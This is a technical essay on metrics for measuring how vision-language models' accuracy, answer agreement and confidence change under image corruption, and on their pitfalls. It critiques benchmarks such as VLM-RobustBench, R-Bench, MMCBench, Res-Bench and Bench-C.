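| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7% | 28.3% | −0.6 | 1.02 | 1.22 |

MiniGPT-4 has the best drop and the best ratio of all 11 models, but its accuracy is close to guessing on both clean and corrupted images. Otter's drop is half of Gemini's, and the two models look equal by ratio, but Gemini is ahead after subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing. With the same subtraction, MiniGPT-4's ratio is 3.3 divided by 2.7, and both numbers are too small for the ratio to mean much.

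In Shi and colleagues' tests, Kosmos-2 scored 34.60% on clean ScienceQA questions and 35.48% on corrupted ones, both below the guessing rate of 35.80%. RRM subtracts the guessing rate from each score, so here it divides one negative number by another and gives 26.67%. That would normally mean the model had lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy above guessing, but its accuracy rose slightly. Shi and colleagues mark the result as meaningless. A simple safeguard is to leave the drop and ratio blank for any model whose clean accuracy is within a few points of its no-image accuracy.

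Ceilings cause the opposite problem. If the questions are so easy that a model gets nearly all of them right, it may lose much of its margin on a blurred image and still pick the right answer. On MMBench, where clean accuracy runs from 85% to 91%, accuracy dropped by one point or less in 304 of Saxena and colleagues' 378 low-severity results (nine models times 42 corruptions). Many of those corruptions may be harmless, but harder questions about the same images could show losses that these miss.

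Error-based metrics behave differently from drops and ratios when accuracy is near 100%. A model that falls from 98% to 95% accuracy has a drop of 3 points and a ratio of 0.97, but it makes 2.5 times as many errors. Such an accurate model would also be a poor reference for corruption error, because dividing by its small error rate would make other models' scores very large.

### Small denominators, negative values and values above 100%

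Visual gain averages 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A one-point drop in accuracy therefore adds about 2 percentage points to the average model's RCE on MMBench and about 8 on MMMU-Pro. At high severity, accuracy fell by 4.55 points on MMBench and 1.65 on MMMU-Pro, yet the mean RCE was higher on MMMU-Pro (13.0%, compared with 9.7%). Saxena and colleagues correctly attribute this to the smaller visual gain on MMMU-Pro, but a reader who sees only the RCE could conclude that corruption reduced accuracy more on that benchmark.

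They also point out that every visual gain in their study is above 7 points, so the division is always possible, but the result still isn't very stable. Their MMMU-Pro percentages appear to come from 324 questions, not the 532 they sampled, because the 31.5% they report for Qwen3-VL-4B matches 102 correct answers out of 324 but no whole number out of 532. If so, the model's visual gain of 7.1 points is a difference of 23 questions.

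This helps to explain two of the paper's most striking results. Averaged over all 133 settings, Qwen3-VL-4B has an RCE of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, meaning it did better on corrupted images than on clean ones. Saxena and colleagues take this, like the model's surplus of wrong-right pairs, as a sign that it hardly uses the images. That may well be true, but the gain is only about half a point (6.8% of 7.1 points), or fewer than two questions. All 133 comparisons also share one clean score, so if the model was slightly unlucky on the clean images, nearly every corruption would appear to help, and about 74% of them did.

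The same model also has two values above 100%, for the strongest upsampling and the strongest elastic distortion, which Saxena and colleagues describe as "truly adversarial corruptions". In both cases the drop was 7.4 points and the visual gain was 7.1, which makes the RCE 104%. The model lost 24 correct answers, compared with the 23 it would have lost with no image. A difference of one answer is too small to show that a corrupted image is worse than none.

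None of this applies to MMBench, where visual gain is at least 43.6 points for every model and the RCE values are much steadier. The highest average RCE is 65.6%, for the strongest upsampling, which means that corruption removed about two thirds of the benefit of having an image. A benchmark that reports RCE should also report the visual gain and the number of questions next to it.

### Worst-case drop and severe-failure rate

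An average over many corruptions can hide large losses on a few of them. Molmo2-8B lost only about 2 points on MMBench on average across all 133 settings, and it lost one point or less on 90.5% of the low-severity corruptions, the highest share of any model. But it also had the largest single loss, 33.9 points under the strongest upsampling.

Saxena and colleagues report two metrics for this. The worst-case drop is the largest drop over all settings. The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy:

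severe failure if drop > 0.1 × clean accuracy

The threshold for A is 9 points, so its 18-point drop counts as a severe failure. The threshold for B is 6 points, so its 4-point drop does not count. On MMBench, InternVL3.5-4B had severe failures in 13 of 133 settings (9.8%).

Worst-case drop suits someone who can't control which corruption will turn up, or who worries that one step in an image pipeline, such as resizing, will break the system. It also gave a clear practical answer on MMBench, where the strongest upsampling was the worst setting for all nine models. But it depends on the list of corruptions, so worst cases from different benchmarks aren't comparable. A benchmark with 133 settings will usually have a larger maximum drop than one with 20, and a more extreme top severity would raise it further.

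The severe-failure rate is less sensitive to a single extreme setting, but its threshold is lower when clean accuracy is lower. Gemma-3-12B scored 33.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images, so a loss of 3.3 points, or about 11 of 324 questions, counts as severe. It failed severely in 27.1% of settings, the highest rate in the study, although its worst drop was 9.9 points. On MMBench it lost up to 32.1 points, but its severe-failure rate was 8.3%.

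Saxena and colleagues also sort drops by fixed thresholds, and call any drop above 10 points catastrophic. Gemma had no catastrophic drops on MMMU-Pro. Fixed thresholds have the reverse problem on this benchmark, because some models gain so little from the image that losing it entirely would lower their accuracy by less than 10 points. Qwen3-VL-4B, with a visual gain of 7.1 points, could have a catastrophic drop only if it did clearly worse than it does without the image.

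### Volatility across resolutions

The metrics so far compare clean images with damaged ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Res-Bench*, measured instead how much accuracy moves as image resolution changes step by step. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who built R-Bench.) They took 1,200 questions and shrank each image to 12 sizes, from 1,344 pixels on the longer side down to 112. They then calculated:

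ACE = sum of |Acc_(i+1) − Acc_i| over neighbouring resolutions

RCE = ACE / average accuracy

ACE stands for Absolute Continuous Error and RCE for Relative Continuous Error. This RCE doesn't use visual gain, and it differs from Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative corruption error. If A and B had only two resolution levels, clean and corrupted, their ACE would equal their drop. A's RCE by this definition would be 18/81 = 22% and B's 4/58 = 7%, so B would look much more robust. Under VLM-RobustBench's RCE, A looked more robust. RCE values from two papers therefore can't be compared without checking the formulas.

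The table shows some of the results, with accuracies and ACE in percentage points. The last column, which Res-Bench doesn't report, is ACE minus the difference in accuracy between the smallest and largest image.

| Model | Average accuracy | ACE | RCE | ACE beyond the overall rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.7 | 29.9 | 0.547 | 6.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 51.0 | 22.2 | 0.428 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 15.7 | 0.299 | 1.3 |
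| mPLUG-Owl3 | 38.5 | 10.9 | 0.282 | 3.8 |

ACE adds the accuracy a model gains as the image gets larger to any erratic rises and falls in accuracy. MiniCPM-o-2.6 improved at every step, from 36.3% to 58.5%, so its ACE is just the 22.2-point gain. A reader who sees only the ACE might think the model is unstable. Li, Wang and colleagues measure steadiness separately with a rank correlation between resolution and accuracy, which is a perfect 1 for this model.

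mPLUG-Owl3 has the lowest ACE and RCE of the eight models, which should make it the most stable. Li, Wang and colleagues doubt this, and suggest that the low values are an artefact of its compressed range of accuracy, from 33.3% to 41.0%. This is the floor effect again. Its erratic movement, at 3.8 points, is larger than GPT-4o's.

Dividing by average accuracy can also make a model look steadier when only its accuracy has improved. Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on images of mixed resolution. On one group of tasks, its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 60.7%, and they report that its RCE fell from 0.539 to 0.478. Multiplying RCE by accuracy gives an ACE of about 24 points before the training and 29 after, so accuracy changed more across resolutions after the training. (The paper's table labels these values ACE, while the text labels them RCE. The text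 is probably right, because the same column contains a 1.23 for text reading. As an ACE, that would mean accuracy moved by 123 points in total, which would require large swings up and down.) Over all tasks, both ACE and RCE fell slightly, from 0.224 to 0.220 and from 0.461 to 0.433.

### Judge scores between 0 and 1

A tester can put average judge scores, such as R-Bench's, into most of these formulas, but not all of the results keep their meaning.

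For free-text answers, corrupted accuracy becomes the average score on corrupted images, and the drop becomes the difference between the average scores on clean and corrupted images. The ratio is less reliable because wrong answers can score above 0. Suppose a judge gives correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0.2 for being relevant. If the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 60%, the average score falls from 0.84 to 0.68, so the ratio is 0.81 instead of 0.75. Guessing causes the same distortion in multiple choice.

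RRM has no direct equivalent for free-text answers, because an open question has no fixed guessing rate. VLM-RobustBench's RCE can be used, and unlike the other metrics, it is unaffected by a judge's errors if their rates stay the same. Such a judge shrinks every difference between two accuracies by the same factor, which cancels because RCE divides one difference by another. In the earlier example, a judge that accepted 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones turned a true fall from 80% to 60% into a measured fall from 77% to 59%. If the model's true accuracy without images is 30%, the measured accuracy is 32%, and RCE is 18/45 = 40%, the same as with a perfect judge (20/50).

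This protection disappears if the judge's errors change with corruption. If the judge accepts 15% of the wrong answers about corrupted images, the measured drop is only 14 points and RCE falls to 31%.

Free-text answers can also distort the no-image test. When asked about a missing picture, a model may reply that it can't see one, and the judge will score that 0. If A always did this, its visual gain would be 90 points instead of 50, and its RCE would fall from 36% to 20% without any change in how it handles blur. A tester can avoid this by telling the model to give its best guess in all three conditions.

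Corruption error is a poor fit for long answers because it treats everything below a perfect score as error, and people averaged only 0.425 on R-Bench's descriptions of corrupted images. If two models score 0.40 and 0.30 there, their errors are 0.60 and 0.70, so the better model's corruption error relative to the other is 86%. That looks like a small improvement, although the better model's score is a third higher.

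The formulas for worst-case drop, severe-failure rate and ACE still work with judge scores, but a judge's random variation affects them more than it affects an average. With a clean score of 0.41, the threshold for a severe failure is 0.041. ACE is affected most because it adds up absolute differences, so random ups and downs can't cancel. If each of 12 average scores had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, a model whose true score never changed would have an ACE of about 12 points, more than mPLUG-Owl3's 10.9. The errors in Res-Bench are probably smaller, since the questions are the same at every resolution. A tester can measure the judge's noise by scoring the same 12 sets of answers twice and comparing the two ACE values.

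## Agreement between answers to the clean and the corrupted image

Unlike the metrics so far, agreement doesn't require reference answers, because it compares a model's answer to the corrupted image with its answer to the clean one. If the model answers "bus" both times, the answers agree even if the photograph doesn't show a bus.

### How MMCBench scores descriptions without references

MMCBench is the fullest example of this approach. Zhang and colleagues (the MMCBench team, not the AutoConverter team) began with 3 million images from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of attractive pictures from the web. They chose 1,000 of them in three steps:

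1. Three small captioning models (ViT-GPT2, BLIP-base and GIT-base) described each clean image and its corrupted copies, one for each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity.
2. A program turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculated the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted descriptions, which measures how closely their embeddings point in the same direction, up to a maximum of 1.
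3. The team kept the 1,000 images with the lowest average similarity and called them the "hard" set. They added a random set for comparison.

Each tested model then described every image and copies of it with 29 kinds of corruption, each at a light and a heavy intensity. The prompt asked for as much detail as possible. Where they could, Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word.

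They calculated two scores with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same embedding space:

fit to the image = cos(clean image, description of the corrupted image)

self-agreement = cos(description of the clean image, description of the corrupted image)

They averaged each score over the images, added up the averages for the 29 corruptions and multiplied by 100, so the maximum is 2,900. The table shows some of the results for the 38 image-to-text models they ranked. The first two score columns are averages over both image sets and both intensities.

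| Model | Fit to the image (rank) | Self-agreement (rank) | Self-agreement, random images, light corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 857 (1) | 1,992 (21) | 2,119 |
| InstructBLIP, 13B | 796 (5) | 2,225 (1) | 2,389 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 795 (7) | 2,207 (2) | 2,404 |
| BLIP-2, Flan-T5 XL | 770 (14) | 2,134 (8) | 2,427 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 754 (18) | 1,631 (32) | 1,901 |
| GIT-large | 678 (26) | 1,704 (30) | 2,046 |
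| BLIP-large | 678 (27) | 1,878 (26) | 2,238 |
| ViT-GPT2 | 453 (37) | 1,704 (29) | 2,169 |

CogVLM's descriptions of corrupted images fitted the clean images best, but 20 models agreed with themselves more closely.

### Short captions and self-agreement

Overall, models that write short captions didn't outrank the chat models, although they could have an advantage in self-agreement because a caption like "a bus on a street" has few details to change when the image gets worse. The BLIP, GIT and ViT-GPT2 models ranked between 26th and 35th, though BLIP-large beat Qwen-VL-Chat.

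However, the hard images put three of these captioners at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues chose the images on which those three were least consistent. On hard images with heavy corruption, BLIP-base scored 627 points below CogVLM (1,192 to 1,819). On random images, BLIP-base was only 50 points behind with heavy corruption and 34 points ahead with light corruption. ViT-GPT2's captions were also more consistent than CogVLM's on the lightly corrupted random images, even though they fitted those images much worse (551 to 886). According to the paper's text, models did better on the hard images than on the random ones, but in its table every model did worse on the hard images.

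Zhang and colleagues don't report the length of the descriptions, so we can't tell from their results how much length matters. BLIP-2, which usually writes one short sentence, had the highest self-agreement on lightly corrupted random images, which fits the idea that short answers are more stable. But LLaVA-1.5, which usually responds to this kind of prompt with a full paragraph, came second overall. CLIP's text encoder processes only the first 77 tokens (roughly 55 words) of a description, so changes after that point don't affect the score.

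To test this, someone could ask each model for one sentence and then for a paragraph, and compare self-agreement at the two lengths. The public *MMCBench* repository contains the code and links to the corrupted data, so the work would mostly be running the models.

### Wrong in the same way twice

Li and colleagues object that a model can get a perfect score by making the same mistake on both images, so the score measures similarity and not robustness. Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning. In their tests of 27 text-to-image models, for example, Lafite ranked first for agreement between its own images but 26th for how well the images matched the original caption.

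Models A and B show how this affects a comparison. Suppose A gives the same wrong answer twice on 4 of its 8 wrong-wrong pairs, and B does so on 30 of its 36. If each question has only one right answer, then:

agreement = share right both times + share with the same wrong answer both times

Agreement is 70 + 4 = 74% for A and 52 + 30 = 82% for B, but more than a third of B's agreement consists of repeated mistakes.

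In practice, repeated wrong answers can make up an even larger share of the agreement. In Bench-C, Sui and colleagues found that models chose the same option on the clean and corrupted image 76.2% of the time, averaged over the 13 models. Models were right both times on 39.9% of pairs, so the other 36.3 points, almost half of the agreement, were repeated wrong answers. Emu3-Chat had the lowest clean accuracy (35.2%) but the third-highest agreement (79.6%). Its corrupted accuracy was 31.1%, so at least 48 of its 80 points of agreement were repeated wrong answers. Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate model on both clean and corrupted images, had a lower agreement of 75.3%.

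A model can also be stable because it makes little use of the image. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested this by rewording questions about medical images, not by corrupting the images. MedGemma-27B changed its answer least often, on 9.4% of rewordings, but 85.0% of its answers stayed the same when the image was removed. The smaller MedGemma-4B changed its answer on 18.2% of rewordings, and 66.4% of its answers stayed the same without the image. A corruption test could also collect answers without the image. If a model's answers to clean images match its no-image answers almost as often as they match its answers to corrupted images, its stability is a poor measure of how well it interprets images.

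Unlike accuracy, agreement doesn't need reference answers, so errors in them can't affect it. A warehouse operator could corrupt a few thousand of its own photographs and measure agreement without paying anyone to write answers. Agreement also falls when one wrong answer replaces another, such as "truck" changing to "tram" for a photograph of a bus, while accuracy stays the same. I would trust agreement more for comparing corruptions on one model than for comparing models, because one model's errors on the clean images are the same for every corruption.

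### What R-Bench's relative robustness measures

To avoid rewarding repeated mistakes, Li and colleagues multiply agreement by the score of the clean answer:

relative robustness = Score(reference, clean answer) × Score(clean answer, corrupted answer)

With right/wrong scoring, the first factor is 0 whenever the clean answer is wrong, so wrong-right and wrong-wrong pairs score 0. If the clean answer is right, the second factor is 1 only when the answer to the corrupted image is the same, and therefore also right. The average over all questions is the share the model gets right both times, which is 0.70 for A and 0.52 for B. R-Bench's published figures fit this reading. For example, GPT-4o's relative robustness on multiple choice at low strength is 0.7471, which is 127 out of 170 questions.

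The tester has to multiply the two scores for each question before averaging. Multiplying the averages instead would give 0.90 × 0.74 = 0.67 for A and 0.60 × 0.82 = 0.49 for B.

The share of questions answered correctly both times can't be higher than clean accuracy. Even if corruption never changed B's answers, its relative robustness would be 0.60, still below A's 0.70. The formula therefore stops rewarding repeated mistakes but still strongly rewards clean accuracy. R-Bench's final ranking averages relative robustness with corrupted accuracy, which gives 0.71 for A and 0.54 for B.

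Partial scores make relative robustness harder to interpret, because multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a number smaller than either. Suppose a description of the clean image scores 0.6 against the reference, and the description of the corrupted image scores 0.6 against the clean one. Their product, the relative robustness, is 0.36, although the second description might score 0.5 against the reference. In R-Bench, GPT-4o's descriptions at low corruption strength scored 0.42 for absolute robustness and 0.23 for relative robustness. Across all 20 models and three strengths, relative robustness for descriptions was 0.15 to 0.28. Even a model that repeated its clean-image description word for word would score no more than its clean score, so these values don't mean that corruption destroyed three quarters of the content.

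The name "relative robustness" can also cause confusion. Sui and colleagues cite R-Bench for it but calculate the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy, on which B scores higher than A.

### Retention and flips

Dividing the share right both times by clean accuracy gives retention, the share of originally correct answers that are still correct after corruption:

retention = right-right / (right-right + right-wrong)

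As before, this is 78% for A and 87% for B. Repeated mistakes don't raise retention, and a model with low clean accuracy can still score 100%.

But retention compares the models on different questions. A's 90 correct answers probably include harder questions that B got wrong from the start. Suppose A also answered all 60 of B's questions correctly on clean images, and kept 54 of those answers. On those shared questions, A's retention is 90%, compared with B's 87%. A's overall retention is lower than B's only because A kept 16 of its other 30 correct answers. When two models differ a lot in clean accuracy, a tester should also report retention on the questions that both got right.

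Some researchers count a flip only when an answer changes between right and wrong, while others count any changed answer. The table shows both counts, along with the other measures, for A, B and the pooled Bench-C results. The Bench-C figure for changes from one wrong answer to another comes from combining the outcome shares with average agreement.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Bench-C |
|---|---|---|---|
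| Right to wrong | 20% | 8% | 12.0% |
| Wrong to right | 2% | 4% | 4.8% |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 4% | 6% | 6.9% |
| Any changed answer | 26% | 18% | 23.8% |
| Net accuracy drop | 18 points | 4 points | 7.2 points |
| Retention | 78% | 87% | 77% |
| Right both times | 70% | 52% | 39.9% |

In Bench-C, about 17% of answers changed between right and wrong, but accuracy fell by only about 7 points because the gains canceled part of the losses. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another, nearly a quarter of all answers changed. Sui and colleagues chose the questions for their sensitivity to corruption, which makes such changes more common.

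Small image changes can also change a model's answer. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made 15 slightly brighter or darker copies of each photograph or diagram and checked whether a model's final answer to a physics question changed.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
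| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by only 1.4 points in clean accuracy, but Claude's flip rate is more than twice as high. These rates seem to count a question as flipped if any of its 15 corrupted copies changed the answer, so they don't measure the chance that a single copy will change it. For GPT-5.5, that chance could be as low as 0.7% if every question were equally likely to flip on each copy, or as high as 9.6% if the same questions flipped on all 15. Reports of flip rates should therefore include the number of copies.

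When corruption flipped their answers, the two open models, Qwen and Gemma, were right only about 30% of the time.

Jung and colleagues also argue that a fixed set of questions can mislead, since high agreement may only mean that the corruptions were too weak to affect the model. For their own benchmark, they sort the altered images for each model by whether the alteration changes its answer. They use the sorted images to test methods for preventing flips, measuring how often a method restores the original answer and how often it leaves stable answers unchanged. A method gets credit for restoring an answer even if that answer was wrong, so Li and colleagues' objection applies here too.

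### Deciding whether two free-text answers agree

Checking whether two free-text answers agree is harder than comparing two multiple-choice letters, because a program has to decide whether "a bus" and "a city bus parked by the kerb" are the same answer.

Exact match counts the two answers as different. Containment counts them as matching if the program removes articles first, because the longer answer contains the word "bus". But the result depends on which answer the program looks for inside the other. For example, it would find "bus" in "it could be a bus or a truck", but not the longer answer in "bus".

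Embeddings give a graded score, but they measure how similar two texts are overall. "A bus on a wet street" and "a truck on a wet street" differ in one word and may score high, even if the question was "What kind of vehicle is on the street?" Two accurate descriptions that mention different details may score lower.

Two descriptions of unrelated pictures also usually have a similarity well above 0, partly because models often reuse phrases such as "The image shows". A tester can estimate this baseline by comparing a model's descriptions of different images. In MMCBench, InstructBLIP's average self-agreement is 0.77 and CogVLM's is 0.69. If both had a baseline of 0.40, their scores would be 62% and 48% of the way from the baseline to 1. But a model that starts every description the same way would have a higher baseline, and some of its apparent stability would come from that habit.

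A language model can judge agreement instead, given the question and both answers. Its instructions need to cover how to treat an answer that is less specific than the other. "A vehicle" follows from "a bus", but "a bus" doesn't follow from "a vehicle", so a judge that checks only one direction could accept a large loss of detail. Checking that each answer implies the other would count this pair as a disagreement. The tester also has to decide how to treat "the image is too blurry to tell", which isn't wrong but doesn't agree with "a bus". MiniGPT-v2, for example, came last in MMCBench because it tended to avoid describing corrupted images.

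### The repeated-run baseline

Many models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question about the same image. The answers to the clean and the corrupted image may therefore disagree even if the corruption had no effect. To measure the effect of this randomness, a tester can ask each question about the clean image twice and calculate how often the two answers agree.

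Suppose a model answers "bus" 80% of the time and "truck" 20% of the time on the clean photograph. Two clean answers agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If blur changes the split to 60% and 40%, a clean answer and a blurred answer agree 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. They disagree 44% of the time, but two clean answers already disagree 32% of the time, so blur added 12 percentage points.

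The baseline can change a comparison between models. Suppose model A's two clean runs agree on 84% of questions and model B's on 96%. Corruption lowers A's agreement to 74%, a loss of 10 points, and B's to 82%, a loss of 14. B has higher raw agreement, but corruption changes more of its answers.

Agreement can also rise above the baseline. If blur made the first model answer "bus" every time, its clean and blurred answers would agree 80% of the time, compared with 68% for two clean runs. Running the corrupted image twice as well makes it possible to detect a change in either direction:

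shift = clean-clean agreement + corrupted-corrupted agreement − 2 × clean-corrupted agreement

The shift is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08 in the first case and 0.68 + 1 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.08 in the second. It is 0 only if the model gives each answer as often on the corrupted image as on the clean one. With real data, the shift can be slightly negative by chance.

R-Bench's results include some wrong-right pairs, in which a model answers wrongly on the clean image and correctly on the corrupted one. Their share is the corrupted accuracy minus the share of questions answered correctly on both images. At low strength, where people can only just see the damage, GPT-4o was right on 139 of 170 corrupted images but on both versions of only 127, so 12 answers became right after corruption. The number was 19 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0 for InstructBLIP. Some of these gains may be real effects of the altered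 image, but random variation between runs or errors by the judge could also produce them.

Greedy decoding removes most of the randomness when a tester runs the model locally. Jung and colleagues repeated one complete set of tests with an open model and got exactly the same 1,040 outputs. That check doesn't cover GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which they accessed through the companies' servers, so part of those models' flip rates may come from ordinary variation between runs.

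Even with perfectly repeatable outputs, a flip doesn't always mean that the model lost visual information. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote identical text about a robot scene until it wrote "another task" instead of "a new task", and then reached a different answer. Such splits mostly happened where the model had two almost equally likely next words, so almost any change to the image could change its choice. The gap between the two words' probabilities was below 0.3 at 93.0% of the points where the texts diverged, compared with 11.7% of other points.

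A tester can check how often answers change for reasons other than the corruption by using a control image that looks identical to the original, such as one with every pixel a single brightness level higher. If 5% of answers change on the control and 8% change under mild blur, the blur probably explains only about 3 percentage points. The control also picks up some of the matching errors, because a program that treats "city bus" and "bus" as different answers will do so on the control image too.

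## Changes in confidence when the answer stays the same

A model can give the same answer to a clean and a corrupted image but with much lower confidence on the corrupted one. Suppose it gives "bus" an 85% chance on the clean photograph and 40% on the blurred one, where "truck" has 35%. It answers "bus" both times, so accuracy and agreement don't change. But a little more blur might change the answer to "truck".

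Changes in confidence are easiest to measure with multiple choice. The model produces a raw score for each option, and a function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Sui and colleagues designed Bench-C's main metric, the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS), to compare these shares on the clean and corrupted image.

### How the Robustness Alignment Score works

RAS has two components. The normalised entropy S measures how widely the shares p are spread over the K options:

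S(p) = −(sum of p_k × log p_k) / log K

It is 0 if one option has the whole share and 1 if all options are equal. The gap C measures how far the model's confidence is from being right:

C = 1 − p_max if the top option is correct, or p_max if it is wrong

Here p_max is the share of the top option. For each component, the shift (ΔS or ΔC) is the value on the corrupted image minus the value on the clean one. The score is:

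RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ × [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ × [−ΔC]₊

The notation [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The middle term, the overconfidence penalty, applies when the gap widens while the shares become more concentrated. The last term, the hesitation penalty, applies when the gap narrows while the shares spread out. RAS ranges from −2 to 1, and higher is better.

In the bus example, suppose the shares for bus, truck, tram and van are 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% on the clean image and 40%, 35%, 15% and 10% on the blurred one. Entropy rises from 0.42 to 0.90, so ΔS is 0.48. The gap widens from 0.15 to 0.60, so ΔC is 0.45. Neither penalty applies, and RAS is −0.45 even though the answer is right both times. The table compares this case with others where "bus" is always correct.

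| Case | Clean shares (bus/truck/tram/van) | Corrupted shares | ΔS | ΔC | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right, less sure | 85/5/5/5 | 40/35/15/10 | +0.48 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| Becomes wrong, unsure | 85/5/5/5 | 35/40/15/10 | +0.48 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Becomes wrong, sure | 85/5/5/5 | 5/90/3/2 | −0.12 | +0.75 | −0.84 |
| Becomes right, unsure | 10/80/5/5 | 40/35/15/10 | +0.39 | −0.20 | +0.12 |
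| Stays wrong, less sure | 10/80/5/5 | 35/40/15/10 | +0.39 | −0.40 | +0.24 |

The confident mistake gets the worst score, as it should. But a model that stays right with 40% confidence scores lower than one that switches to a wrong answer with the same confidence, because below 50% confidence a wrong answer has a smaller gap than a right one. For the same reason, staying wrong scores higher here than becoming right.

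### Results by outcome

Sui and colleagues averaged these quantities over all 13 models for each of the four outcomes:

| Outcome | Mean RAS | ΔS | ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-right | −0.019 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| Right-wrong | −0.709 | 0.106 | 0.679 |
| Wrong-right | 0.462 | 0.012 | −0.516 |
| Wrong-wrong | −0.021 | 0.012 | −0.006 |

When a model's answer stayed correct, its confidence fell by only about 2 percentage points on average. Some answers may have lost far more confidence and others gained some, but the average gives little sign of a large hidden loss.

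For right-wrong pairs, ΔC equals the clean confidence plus the corrupted confidence, minus 1. A ΔC of 0.679 therefore means that the two confidences averaged about 84%. Even if every clean answer had 100% confidence, confidence in the new wrong answers would still average 68%, so the models were usually quite sure of their mistakes.

In the wrong-wrong pairs, the gap narrowed slightly, so RAS would be just above 0 without the penalties. It is negative because a change in confidence often triggers one of them. A model that becomes more confident in a wrong answer tends to incur the overconfidence penalty, while one that becomes less confident, as a user would want, tends to incur the hesitation penalty.

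Weighting the four means by how often each outcome occurred gives an overall RAS of about −0.080. Pairs whose answers changed between right and wrong account for nearly 80% of that, so RAS mostly reflects changes that accuracy already measures. Ranking the 13 models by RAS gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy drop (Spearman correlation 0.96).

Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on corrupted images (55.2%) but the worst RAS (−0.118). Sui and colleagues describe this as silent damage behind answers that stay correct. But the model also had the largest accuracy drop, at 11.5 points, so much of its low score must come from answers that became wrong. RAS is more informative when models have similar accuracy drops. Falcon2 lost 4.0 points and mPLUG-Owl3 lost 4.9, but mPLUG-Owl3 had the better RAS (−0.049, compared with −0.058).

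### When RAS favours overconfidence

A calibrated model is right as often as its confidence implies, for example on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. RAS doesn't always reward calibration. Suppose corruption lowers two models' accuracy from 90% to 70%. One is calibrated and lowers its confidence from 90% to 70% to match, while the other is overconfident and stays at 100%. The calibrated model's average gap rises by 0.24, from 0.18 to 0.42, and the overconfident model's rises by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30. The calibrated model therefore loses more, even before any penalties.

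Squaring the gap for each question would fix this. The cautious model's average would then rise by 0.12 and the overconfident model's by 0.20. Sui and colleagues note that their gap describes a single question and doesn't estimate a model's calibration.

Rehman and Shafique include calibration in BRUCE's index through expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They use the absolute change in this error, so the index penalizes a model whose calibration improves on corrupted images as much as one whose calibration worsens by the same amount.

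### Why confidence is hard to compare between models

Sui and colleagues state that the option shares are not calibrated probabilities and support comparisons only within one model. Some models produce more extreme shares than others, which changes RAS. If a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one, ΔC is 0.90 when its confidence in both answers is 95%, but 0.10 when it is 55%. A model with flatter shares can therefore look more robust despite making the same mistakes.

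Entropy can differ greatly between models. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) applied one entropy threshold to three models answering questions about clean medical images. LLaVA-Med's answers exceeded the threshold on 98% to 100% of questions, depending on the dataset, compared with 16% to 47% for MedGemma. A benchmark that applied the same threshold to both models would exclude almost all of LLaVA-Med's answers before any images were corrupted.

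Sui and colleagues chose questions for Bench-C that are sensitive to corruption, so they present these results as patterns of failure, not as estimates of how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

### Confidence in a written answer

An open question has no list of options to compare. The simplest substitute is the probability that the model gave to the words it wrote. Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *HalluPrism*, use the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's N tokens (words or parts of words):

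c = exp((1/N) × sum of log p(token))

They then measure how sensitive a model is to blur, cropping, darkness and noise:

V = 0.6 × share of answers that change + 0.4 × min(2 × average change in c, 1)

If a model gives the same answer every time but its confidence changes by 0.2 on average, V is 0.16. Prakash and colleagues use V to help identify the type of error, such as a wrong spatial relation, rather than to rank models by robustness.

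Stable token probabilities are weak evidence that a model still detects the object. Prakash and colleagues replaced each image with a blank one and measured how much of the model's confidence remained. This score was the largest of their three in 99.7% of about 58,000 examples.

Answers can also stay the same after blur has removed the visible detail. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy on RePOPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present, fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur. Answers that never changed at any blur level were still 93.3% correct. But an unchanged answer is as accurate on the blurred image as on the clean one, so the 93.3% alone doesn't show that the model could still detect the objects. A model that defaults to "no" when it can't detect an object would keep all its earlier correct "no" answers.

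Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested token probability on 100 food photographs. In severe low light, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its average token probability fell by only 0.057. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.92 on clean images and 0.62 in severe low light. The model answered only one clean image wrong, so the fall in AUROC is hard to interpret, but 0.62 is poor in itself.

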